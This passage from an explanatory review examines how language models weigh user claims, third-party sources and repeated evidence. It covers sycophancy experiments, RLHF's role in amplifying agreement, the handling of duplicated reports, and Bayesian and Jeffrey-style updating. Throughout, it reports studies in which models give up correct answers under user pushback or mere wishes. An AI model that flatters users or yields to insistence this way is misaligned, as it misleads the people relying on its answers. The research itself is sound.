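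Even so, giving the user slightly more weight can be rational, because a third party's opinion reaches the model through the user, who may have misreported it. Suppose GPT-4o-mini treated every speaker as right 60 percent of the time, and users as reporting other people's opinions accurately 90 percent of the time. A reported opinion would then be right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. It would shift the log-odds by 0.32, and the user's own opinion would shift them by 0.41. The measured values are 0.32 and 0.40, so GPT-4o-mini's results give no reason to suspect sycophancy. No explanation of this kind works for Llama 3.2 1B, which would have to treat users as well informed when they give their own opinions and as no better than chance when they report someone else's.

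### Testing a model against its own probabilities

Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the user's opinion pulled a model away from conclusions that followed from its own estimates. They asked each model for its prior probability of X and for the probability of the evidence, E, if X were true and if X were false. Applying Bayes' rule to these figures gives the posterior the model should have reached.

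The Bayesian error is the typical distance between this figure and the probability the model states. A complete test would also account for how likely the user would be to hold this opinion if X were true and if it were false. This calculation leaves the opinion out, so it gives the user no weight. Some of what it counts as error could therefore be a sensible response to testimony.

Extra deference can bring a model closer to this standard by accident. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the evidence has a probability of 0.6 if X is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the correct posterior is 0.75. A model that under-updates might estimate 0.60. If the user's opinion raises the log-odds by 0.55, the average increase for Llama 3.2 3B compared with no opinion, the estimate becomes 0.72 and the error shrinks from 15 points to 3. The same increase would move a model that over-updates from 0.85 to 0.91 and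 raise its error from 10 points to 16.

In GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion raised the error by 9.7 points where the model had over-updated and lowered it by 10.4 points where it had under-updated. The model's overall error hardly changed, while that of Llama 3.2 1B rose by 5.9 points. Atwell and colleagues rightly decline to call the reductions an improvement in reasoning. The increases are also less informative than they look, because the researchers selected cases in which the estimate was already too high and the user's opinion pushed it higher, which always increases the error.

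They then trained Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. BayesSFT started from the 600 questions on which the model's estimate without an opinion was closest to its Bayesian posterior, and trained the model to give the same estimate whoever held the opinion. BayesDPO showed the model two candidate estimates and rewarded the more Bayesian one. Both methods significantly reduced the Bayesian error, with or without an opinion in the prompt. Their effects on deference were more mixed:

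| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | Named person's opinion | Further shift for the user | Total shift from no opinion to the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| After BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| After BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

BayesSFT nearly eliminated the user's advantage, but mostly by making the model more responsive to everyone else. With five sampled estimates, the total shift rose from 0.51 to 0.77. BayesDPO lowered the total by either measure. A smaller gap between users and third parties therefore doesn't mean a model has become less credulous. A study that reported only the gap would have made BayesSFT look like the better method.

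### Better sources than the user

In October 2026, Shapira and colleagues ran a broader comparison on GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam questions that the models answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a wrong option. To make the error convincing, they chose the wrong option that another model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked as most plausible.

The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the user believed it than when the user had heard it from a friend or another unnamed person. But experts, reference works and lookup tools had far more influence than either. An independent source's influence also grew with its stated accuracy (20, 50 or 90 percent). Even a source with 20 percent accuracy should get some weight, because these questions have up to ten options, and a random guess among ten is right only 10 percent of the time.

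One comparison in particular is hard to explain as approval-seeking. A user who merely reported that a tool had returned the wrong answer moved most of the models nearly as far as a real tool result did. The person to please is the same whether the message is "I believe the answer is B" or a report of what a tool returned, and only the apparent evidence differs.

The researchers also set the user against another source. For example, a prompt might say that a university professor favoured one wrong answer and that the user believed another. They swapped the two answers between speakers so that neither source benefited from having the more plausible one. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the more credible source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. A model that mainly tended to agree with the user would have sided with the user more often.

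The user's answer still gets more weight than an unnamed person's, but as with GPT-4o-mini, this can be explained without assuming favoritism toward users. Someone who writes "I asked someone else, and they said the answer was B" has passed on an answer without endorsing it, and may have asked because they didn't know.

### Deference and stubbornness

If agreement with users is part of a general readiness to accept claims, a model that resists users may resist everyone. Shapira and colleagues tested this using questions where the model's first answer was right and the speaker endorsed a wrong one, and an equal number where the model was wrong and the speaker endorsed the right answer.

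| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 appears much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5 in the first column, but it also ignored most of what credible sources told it, including corrections it needed. The difference between its two rates is only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 may have been more confident in its first answers, and so harder for any speaker to persuade. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, so they also compared each model with itself under different instructions.

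The researchers added system prompts that warned against agreeing too readily with the user but did not mention other sources. With these warnings, the models adopted the user's answers less often, but they also adopted answers from credible sources less often. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models and 0.90 for the open models, where the researchers also tried altering internal activations.

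### Removing a thousand weights

Two behaviours can rise and fall together without sharing a cause inside the model. To look for a shared cause, Shapira and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B for the weights that supported sycophantic answers. For each model, they collected 512 examples in which the model gave in to a user's wrong suggestion or unexplained doubt. They then estimated how much less likely those replies would become if each weight w were set to zero, measured by the increase in loss (the negative logarithm of a reply's probability). To a first approximation, this increase is −w times the slope of the loss with respect to w. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the remaining weights to zero, roughly one in ten million.

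On new questions with the same wording, the share of answers that users could change fell from 57 to 38 percent in Llama and from 51 to 29 percent in Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. The models still did about as well on most general tests and could learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt. But they responded less to reliable sources, even though the examples used to choose the weights included no such sources. The next table gives the average log-odds shift toward an endorsed answer.

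| Claim | Llama: before → after | Qwen: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| User endorses a wrong answer | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Reliable source endorses a wrong answer | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| User endorses the right answer | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| Reliable source endorses the right answer | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, reliable sources lost slightly more of their influence than users did. In Qwen, users lost slightly more.

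The researchers then repeated the search using only examples in which the model had followed a reliable source. Of the 1,000 weights this search found, 30 percent were also in the original set in Qwen and 39 percent in Llama. Repeating the original search with fresh examples of sycophancy gave overlaps of 70 and 85 percent, so those figures are a realistic upper limit. A search based on factual recall, with no claims in the prompt, found a set that overlapped with the original by only about 1 percent.

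These results show that some of the same weights help both users and other sources change an answer, but not that those weights are used to evaluate evidence. Nearly all the prompts named an option and then asked for one, so the shared weights might just make a model more likely to repeat an option that someone has mentioned. The recall questions can't rule this out, because they mentioned no options.

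Another result from the experiment makes this more plausible. Some test prompts expressed only a wish for a particular answer, such as "I'd be pleased if you said X." A wish is not evidence of what is true, yet these prompts changed 58 percent of Llama's answers and 74 percent of Qwen's. Removing the weights cut these rates to 39 and 36 percent, so the weights contribute to giving in to wishes as well as responding to claims. For these two models, the responses to wishes are the best evidence that accommodation is part of the explanation. A system prompt asking the model to consider whether the user's claims were correct reduced Llama's rate to 4 percent for wishes and 22 percent for the original opinions and doubts. With that reminder, Llama did treat a belief as better evidence than a wish, but its accuracy on a general knowledge test also dropped from 57 to 36 percent.

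The overlap covers only answers to factual questions. Removing the weights did not consistently reduce excessive praise for a user's work or approval of a user's conduct. A desire for the user's approval could cause those behaviours even if it had little effect on factual answers.

### How training could create a habit of agreeing

The case for the approval account comes mainly from how developers train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes replies that the reward model scores highly more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when this process increases agreement with false claims in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026).

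As with a reward for following hints, training of strength k ideally multiplies the probability of a reply with reward R by e^(kR), before rescaling. Grouping the replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user gives

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average e^(kR) of agreeing replies) / (average e^(kR) of correcting replies)

Agreement increases if the first average is larger. If every agreeing reply scores g more than every correcting one, the log-odds of agreeing rise by k × g. In the usual kind of reward model, g is the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. Suppose k is 2 and raters prefer the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time, which makes g 0.41. A model that used to agree with a false claim in 10 percent of its replies would then agree in 20 percent.

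This account also predicts that a confident model will seldom give in. If the model agreed in 0.1 percent of replies before training, the same training would raise the rate to about 0.2 percent. A Bayesian listener would also change its mind least when confident, so we can't use this pattern to distinguish the two accounts.

Even if most raters like agreement, the effect may not occur, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The average log-odds are then −0.28, so weak training will reduce agreement.

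To measure how often real reward models score agreement above correction, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write N replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing replies had the higher average reward and less common on the others. The model was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF than before it.

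The reward models still favoured correction on most prompts, so RLHF does not always teach agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest that some raters reward agreement because they prefer supportive replies, while others do so because they share the user's misconception and think the agreeing reply is correct. They conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it, but have not tested the penalty on a model.

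### Going along with a premise

In *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance*, Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky (2026) offer an explanation of why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs, based on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. Listeners accommodate when they let an unstated assumption pass so that the conversation can continue. For example, someone who hears "My sister is picking me up" doesn't usually ask for proof that the speaker has a sister. Epistemic vigilance is listeners' alertness to claims and speakers they shouldn't trust.

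On this view, a model can go along with a claim because the conversation seems to call for it, without regarding the user as reliable or trying to win approval. This fits the finding by Botas and colleagues that every model they tested deferred more when the user assigned a task than in conversation, since a request for a report or a poster often presupposes the facts to be included. In one example, a user asked for a sign that included an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one, which shows that a model can do what the user asked without accepting the premise. But the researchers did not attribute the same premises to anyone else, so their experiment can't show whether models accommodate users more than other people.

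### When the user cannot see the answer

Shapira and colleagues tested whether models' answers depend on who will see them. In one condition, they told the four frontier models that the user would see the answer and might respond. In the other, they said that only an independent grader would see it and that the user could never find out what it said. In both, they told the models that only factual correctness would affect the score. The user's false belief shifted the models' answers by similar amounts in the two conditions.

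This null result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and whether the user could reply. They also added a second decision to some prompts to check that the models could use information about the audience. In one version, the model could choose RELAY, which earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, or SAFE, which earned 0.4 points either way. The best choice therefore depended on whether the user would receive the response.

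The result is good evidence against the version of the approval account in which a model works out what will please the reader. It doesn't fully rule that version out, because both conditions removed the reward for pleasing anyone. A stronger test would also tell some models that the user's rating determined their score.

If a model agrees with users just as often when told they won't see its reply, it may still be agreeing out of a trained habit. Raters' approval changes the model's weights during training. Afterwards, the words "I believe the answer is B" can be enough to make B more likely, even if the prompt also says that the user will never see the reply. The model would have learned to agree less in private only if training had rewarded private and visible answers differently, and ordinary preference data give little reason to expect that.

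Two experiments would better separate a habit of favoring users from a judgment about evidence. One would give the user and a third party the same stated accuracy, say 70 percent on similar questions, and have each endorse the same answer directly. Shapira and colleagues stated an accuracy only for independent sources, so their user and third-party conditions did not tell the models how reliable each speaker was. If the user still had more influence with equal accuracies, reliability could not explain the difference. The other experiment would measure that difference in the same model before and after preference training. If it existed before training, as it did in OPT, Pythia and Falcon, human approval could have strengthened it but not created it.

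## How much should a repeated claim count, and how much does it count?

A model with a habit of agreeing with users might also give way when a user simply says the same thing again. Whether it should depends on what the repetition adds. Return to the model that gives A a credence of 0.80 and hears B from someone who is right 70 percent of the time. That report multiplies the odds of A by 0.3/0.7. If three people reach B separately, the odds fall to

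4 × (3/7)³ = 0.31

which is a credence of 0.24. If one person says B three times, the credence stays at 0.63, where the first statement put it. The model should therefore switch when a second independent person agrees, which lowers the credence to 0.42, but not when the first person insists.

### Conditional independence

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reports are conditionally independent. This means that once we know which answer is right, one person's report tells us nothing about what another will say. If U₁ and U₂ are statements by two people that the answer is B, then

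P(U₁ and U₂ | B is right) = P(U₁ | B is right) × P(U₂ | B is right)

and the same holds if A is right. The reports are still correlated for someone who doesn't know the answer. In the example, the second person has a 38 percent chance of saying B before anyone has spoken and a 45 percent chance after the first person has said it, because the first report makes B more likely to be right.

People can meet this condition even if they start from the same information. Three students who each work through the same exam question can make separate mistakes, so their agreement is good evidence. If two of them copied the third, the three answers rest on one calculation and should count as one piece of evidence.

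When reports are not independent, the likelihood ratio of each new report has to take account of the earlier ones:

P(U₂ | B is right, and U₁) / P(U₂ | A is right, and U₁)

If a user who has said B would say it again whether or not it was true, the probability of the repetition is 1 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the repetition leaves the probability of B unchanged.

Many real cases fall in between. Suppose three people learned the answer from the same textbook, which is right with probability 0.81, and each misremembers it 18 percent of the time. Each is still right about 70 percent of the time, but when the textbook is wrong they tend to be wrong together. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) use a model of this form in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. They measure dependence as the correlation between the correctness of two reports from one source, which is about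 0.3 for the textbook readers. The table applies their parameters to the running example.

| Dependence between the reports | Credence in A after one report of B | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 1 (copies) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

No number of textbook readers could lower the credence below 0.48, because even a listener who knew exactly what the textbook said would have only one report from a source that is right 81 percent of the time. If two of the three say B and one says A, the evidence for B is worth exactly one report at any dependence below 1.

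### When persistence is evidence

A user who repeats an objection has usually seen the model's reply. They may have read its reasons, checked again or thought of an argument, so the model should treat the repeated objection as a new report with its own likelihood ratio.

Suppose the model explains why it prefers A, and the user still says B. If 90 percent of users who are right would persist at this point, and 60 percent of users who are wrong would too, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and the credence in A falls from 0.63 to 0.53. If a clearer explanation meant that only 30 percent of mistaken users persisted, the ratio would be 3, the credence would fall to 0.36, and the model should switch. Persistence is therefore stronger evidence after a good explanation than after a bare "I'm confident it's A". With the original figures, if the user backs down instead, the credence in A rises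 to 0.87, higher than before the conversation began.

Each further round of insistence need not count as much as the first. The rates of 90 and 60 percent could arise if half of users never back down, while the other half persist 80 percent of the time when right and 20 percent when wrong. Suppose the model offers a fresh explanation after every objection, and the users in the second half reconsider each time. After a second round of persistence, the credence in A is 0.52. After ten rounds it is back up to 0.61, because most people who are still objecting would object regardless, like the unreliable speakers in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

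A user who redoes a calculation gives a second report, but people tend to repeat their own mistakes, so one of the middle rows of the table probably fits better than the first. An argument is different because the model can often assess it directly. If users who are right would produce an argument this good half the time, and mistaken users a tenth of the time, the likelihood ratio is 5 and the credence in A falls from 0.63 to 0.26. A proof that the model can check settles the question regardless of who sent it. A poor argument can count against B if a user who was right would probably have given a better one.

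### Repeated text against a better source

Repetition alone can outweigh a source's credibility. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families two tables with conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or product. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they named the tables' sources. Eleven models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The researchers then strengthened a social media claim in three ways and set it against a government table.

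| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in the models' preference (points) | Source the models then preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 | Social media |
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 | Government |

A Bayesian listener would show no change in the first row and the same change in the other two, since a second user's support counts the same wherever it is printed. But printing the table twice moved the models about 30 points, and attributing the second copy to someone else added only about 4. The models had to answer without written reasoning, so the result may not hold for models that can first work out who said what. In most cases, telling the models to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition weakened the effect but did not restore the original ranking.

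The number of publishers mattered more in an experiment on news reports. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) asked four models whether claims about invented people were true, so the models had almost no evidence except the reports. The table shows how many of 80 false claims each model accepted. The models accepted true claims at nearly the same rates.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
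|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that all reprint one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

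Llama gave no extra weight to copies from a single outlet, but it did to copies from three. Publication by different outlets is weak evidence that reports are independent, because newspapers often reprint agency stories or share articles with other papers under the same owner. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9 percent of 200,000 sampled English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The models should also have treated identical wording as a sign that the reports shared a source. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro was significantly more likely to accept differently worded reports than identical ones, and Llama was more likely to accept identical ones.

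Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the only model that consistently followed the note, but it overcorrected. Its acceptance rate fell to zero, when it should have returned to about 64 percent because three reprints of one wire story still count as one report. The forced choice between true and false may partly explain the drop. When Gemini could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim that carried the note.

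### Telling a copy from a new observation

Some models give a separate observation much more weight than a repeated report when the prompt describes where each report came from. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) measured how often a model's choice between two conflicting accounts changed as they added support for one of them. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating a report changed 2.0 percent of choices, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation changed 5.7 percent. Giving that speaker a separate observation changed a further 58.7 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for GPT-5.4 and 42.3 percent for GPT-6 Sol.

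These results are close to what the arithmetic requires, although counting choices can miss changes in credence too small to alter the answer. But in a second design that also varied the sources' track records and the quality of the evidence, separate observations made a difference of only 0.7 points for GPT-6 Sol. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single weight describes how a model treats independence.

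Kawada and Kellis repeated a tool's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem two, four and eight times in a row. The nine models they tested largely ignored the repeats. Eight copies shifted the log-odds of the wrong answer by 18 percent less to 27 percent more than one copy did, depending on the model. But a single copy raised the log-odds by at least 14.6, which multiplies the odds by more than two million. If we take these token probabilities at face value, the models discounted the repeats sensibly but gave the first copy far too much weight.

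The models also undercounted agreement between distinct messages. The combined effect of two messages fell short of the sum of their separate effects, and the shortfall grew by 0.39 to 0.71 for each unit of log-odds that the first message contributed. Conditionally independent sources should produce no shortfall. Kawada and Kellis attribute it to the low weight these models give their prior log-odds. The credence after the first message becomes the prior for the second, so the models discount it too.

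Suppose the weight is 0.4, the model starts undecided, and each message adds 2. The log-odds after one, two and three messages are

2, then 0.4 × 2 + 2 = 2.8, then 0.4 × 2.8 + 2 = 3.12

A Bayesian listener would reach 2, 4 and 6, but the discounting listener cannot pass 3.33, however many independent witnesses agree. Seven of the nine models discounted the first message less than the discounting rule predicts. The other two, both Llama models with 70 billion parameters, discounted it more.

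### Partly shared errors

Shao and colleagues tested whether models could weigh reports that are neither copies nor fully independent. Each prompt described two sources that gave three reports each, with each report 65 percent likely to be right, and included all the figures needed to calculate the answer. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as 3 independent reports when the dependence between their errors is 0, as 1.70 when it is 0.3, as 1.27 when it is 0.6, and as 1 when it is 1.

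Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in all but three of 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the three reports total weights of 3.9, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.9 at the four levels of dependence, so it counted three copies almost as three witnesses. GPT-6 Luna made the opposite error, mostly staying near the prior and counting the three reports as less than one at both intermediate levels. Two older open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, counted three copies as 3.4 and 5.5 reports.

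Opus and Sol ran with reasoning on, and Haiku and Luna with it off, so this comparison does not show that the weaker models lack the ability. Writing out the working clearly helped. When a change to the answer instruction cut Haiku's average reply from 189 tokens to 15, its nearly exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998.

The models also matched the full-information posterior less often when the prompt described the dependence only in words, without figures. Opus matched it in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Some loss was unavoidable because the calculation needs those figures.

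### Telling models to count each source once

An obvious remedy is to have the model count each source once, so Shao and colleagues told models to use only each source's earliest report. They scored the answers by their squared distance from the exact posterior. When the reports were copies, the instruction reduced Haiku's average error from 0.031 to 0.001. When the three reports had independent errors, it increased the error from 0.014 to 0.043, because the model then discarded good evidence. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and in the independent case their error rose from almost nothing to 0.044, equivalent to being wrong by about 21 percentage points. A vaguer note, saying that copies add nothing but that different reports from one source may add something, did almost no harm but also helped little.

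The same trade-off appears in *Copies or Sources?* (2026), a study by Gao and colleagues of how models combine restated evidence. According to Shao and colleagues, the study found that statements about sources can reduce a model's response even to distinct documents, by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds.

Software can instead remove the copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and showed the models one report from each group of copies. Phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from at least 57 percent to 9 percent, while its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell from at least 56 percent to 7 percent, but its acceptance of true claims also fell by 10 points. A detector based on shared wording linked none of the copies that language models had rewritten, so the researchers added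 a test of whether a later report named any people, places or organisations missing from the earlier one. This test caught most machine rewrites but only 17 percent of ordinary articles derived from the same source.

### Training on the origin of reports

Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to answer as if repeated tables had appeared only once. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, answered each question without repetition. The trained copy, the student, had to reproduce those answers both with and without it. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities, the training minimised

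0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 78 percent when a government agency opposed a social media user. In a comparison between a government table and one with no source, it reduced the effect by 79 percent while keeping 72.5 percent of the model's original preference for the government. Schuster and colleagues used a type of source the model had not seen in training. But the repeated material in the training examples was always a copy, so the model could not learn from them how much to update when a second source agreed independently.

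In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on both tasks. Their synthetic prompts give each source's past record and state whether a report describes a new observation or relays an earlier one. The Bayesian target counts each observation once, however many reports repeat it. It also treats the source's reliability as unknown, so a second observation from the same source counts slightly less than the first. For a source that has been right 7 times and wrong 3 times, with a uniform prior over its reliability, the likelihood ratio is 2 for the first observation and 1.8 for a second that agrees. The same would apply to a user who made a new check.

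Training on the correct probability for each prompt separately was not enough. After eight relays with no new evidence, the log-odds had drifted by an average of 1.01 in Qwen3-4B and 1.11 in Phi-4-mini. The researchers' method, Latent Quotient Evidence Training (LQET), adds comparisons between related prompts. Let z be the log-odds that the model gives to YES, and t the log-odds that Bayes' rule gives. LQET penalises departures from two equations:

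z(relays added) − z(original) = 0

z(relays and new observation) − z(relays) = t(new observation) − t(original)

The first keeps relays from changing the answer, and the second makes a new observation count in full after them. Another penalty applies if the order of two observations changes the result. With L for the average penalty of each kind, the quantity that training minimises is

L(correct probabilities) + 4 × L(relays) + 2 × L(new observations) + L(order)

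LQET reduced the drift to 0.09 in Qwen and 0.12 in Phi. A model could avoid drift by ignoring all new reports, so Huang and colleagues compared pairs of reports with the same author and stated result, where one was a relay and the other a new observation. After ordinary training, the models showed only 3 percent (Qwen) and 7 percent (Phi) of the correct difference between the two. After LQET, they showed 78 and 77 percent. Part of the improvement may come from more varied training material, since LQET used 13 versions of each case and ordinary training used 7.

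They also simulated people who repeat a model's conclusions back to it, and do so more often when the model sounds confident. LQET reduced the resulting errors by 65 to 91 percent. Users quote a model's earlier answers too, but they seldom label them as the prompts did. LQET doesn't teach a model to work out where a claim came from without such labels.

### The same user, again

Experiments on pushback often include only one objection. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and challenged each answer once. The models replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 42 and 43 percent of cases, and corrected a wrong answer in only 12.5 and 14 percent.

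In one of Aamir and Bin Adil's four challenges, the user says, "Everyone I've asked says that's wrong." If that is true, it should count for more than one person's doubt. Qwen abandoned 42 percent of its right answers after this challenge, compared with 50 percent after "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For Llama, the figures were 45 and 38 percent. Neither difference was among those they found statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that either model gave weight to the number of people.

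Guo and colleagues' medical tests ran over several turns, but each turn introduced a different wrong option, so they didn't measure the effect of insisting on one claim. The experiments on copied evidence separate repetition from a new observation, but none of them had a user return with an argument. They therefore can't show whether a model that gives in at the third objection has responded to a reason or to repetition.

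Counting how often a model switches answers over several turns would not show whether repeating an objection changes its credence. Suppose the model's credence in A drops to 0.63 after the first objection and stays there. If it samples a new answer after each of three identical objections, 75 percent of conversations will include at least one B answer, even though the second and third objections had no effect on its credence.

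A better experiment would measure the model's credence after every turn and vary what the user adds. The user could repeat the same words, say they have checked again, or give a sound or an irrelevant argument. The experiment would also need Huang and Zhang's control, a replay without the objection. If the user only repeats the same words, credence would fall from 0.63 to 0.42 to 0.24 in a model that treats each message as a new witness, but stay at 0.63 in one that recognises the repetition.

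## Does the order of claims matter?

If one person says that the answer is A and another says that it is B, the order in which a listener hears them is often accidental. Whether that order affects the listener's final credence depends on how the listener updates. Jeffrey's rule spreads a change of credence in one claim to related claims, but it leaves open how to specify the change. It can be specified as the credence the listener ends up with or as the factor by which the odds change, and order is irrelevant only if it is specified as a factor.

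### Fixing the final credence

Suppose two trains use the same line, and a model expects both to be late or both to be on time:

| | 8:45 late | 8:45 on time |
|---|---|---|
| 8:15 late | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 8:15 on time | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Let E be the claim that the 8:15 is late and F the claim that the 8:45 is late. The model's credence in each is 0.5. Ana then says that the 8:15 is late, and Ben says that the 8:45 is on time. Suppose the model always responds to Ana by setting its credence in E to 0.8 and to Ben by setting its credence in F to 0.3, and updates its other credences by Jeffrey's rule.

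If Ana speaks first, the model scales the top row up to a total of 0.8 and the bottom row down to 0.2. This raises F to 0.68, because delays on this line usually occur together. Ben's message then lowers F to 0.30, which lowers E to 0.63. If Ben speaks first, F falls to 0.30 and E falls to 0.38. Ana's message then raises E to 0.80 and F to 0.52. Depending on their order, the same two messages therefore lead the model to conclude either that the 8:45 is probably on time or that it is slightly more likely to be late than not.

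With a single claim E, the last value replaces any earlier one. If the model sets the probability of E to 0.8 for one speaker and then to 0.3 for another, it ends at 0.3, and in the opposite order it ends at 0.8.

Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out when updates of this kind commute, meaning they give the same result in either order. Setting the credence in E must leave the credence in F unchanged, and vice versa, a condition they call Jeffrey independence. For two yes-or-no claims, it holds only if the claims are independent or neither update changes anything. If all four cells in the table had been 0.25, both orders would have ended with E at 0.80 and F at 0.30. Claims in one conversation are usually about related matters, so the condition will seldom hold.

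### Multiplying the odds

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap identified the source of the problem in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. A final credence reflects all the listener's evidence, including what they knew before the latest message. When Ben speaks first, moving F from 0.5 to 0.3 divides its odds by 2.3. When he speaks second, moving F from 0.68 to 0.3 divides them by 5.0. Ben's message therefore has more than twice the effect on the odds in the second case, although he used the same words.

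Hartry Field proposed a remedy in 1978. Each piece of evidence comes with a claim E and a number β, which multiplies the odds of E:

P′(E) = β × P(E) / [β × P(E) + P(not-E)]

Jeffrey's rule then adjusts the other credences as before. For testimony, β is the likelihood ratio of the speaker's message. Suppose Ana's message multiplies the odds that the 8:15 is late by 4, and Ben's multiplies the odds that the 8:45 is on time by 7/3. These ratios would raise a credence of 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.7, respectively.

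| Possibility | Starting credence | Factor from Ana | Factor from Ben | Final credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both late | 0.4 | 4 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Only the 8:15 late | 0.1 | 4 | 7/3 | 0.26 |
| Only the 8:45 late | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Neither late | 0.4 | 1 | 7/3 | 0.26 |

The last column is the product of the entries in each row, rescaled so that the column sums to 1. E ends at 0.71 and F at 0.48 whoever speaks first, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. The calculation assumes that Ana and Ben have not conferred and that each knows only about the train they mention.

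The factors have to multiply odds rather than probabilities. As Wagner explains in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Jeffrey once tried to simplify Field's method by using the ratio of new to old probability. In the trains example with Ana first, Ben's message multiplies the probability of a late 8:45 by 0.44 and the probability of a punctual one by 2.19. If Ben speaks first, the same multipliers turn the two starting probabilities of 0.5 into 0.22 and 1.09, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Jeffrey found that rescaling the resulting numbers fixes this, but he never published the correction.

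In 2002, Wagner stated the general principle that two listeners have learned the same thing when their odds have changed by the same factors, even if they end with different credences. If each message changes the odds by the same factors in both orders, the final credences agree. Wagner also proved that, under mild conditions, the final credences differ if the factors differ between orders. One exception is two messages about the same claim, for which only the product of the factors matters, so factors of 2 and 6 have the same effect as factors of 3 and 4.

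Field took β to measure the direct effect of a sensory stimulus, but Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that repeated exposure to one stimulus would then drive the credence towards 1. With β = 4, five glances at the same blurred departure board would raise a credence from 0.5 to 0.999. Wagner keeps Field's formula but drops the link to the stimulus. β can then describe what the person learns, and it will be close to 1 for a second identical glance, as it is for a repeated message.

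An updating rule can commute, giving the same final credences whatever order the evidence comes in, and still be useless. Pettigrew and Weisberg give the examples of a stubborn rule that never changes any credence and a perverse one that lowers the credence in a claim when it should raise it. A model that ignores every user would therefore pass a test of order, so such a test also has to check that the model responds to the claims at all.

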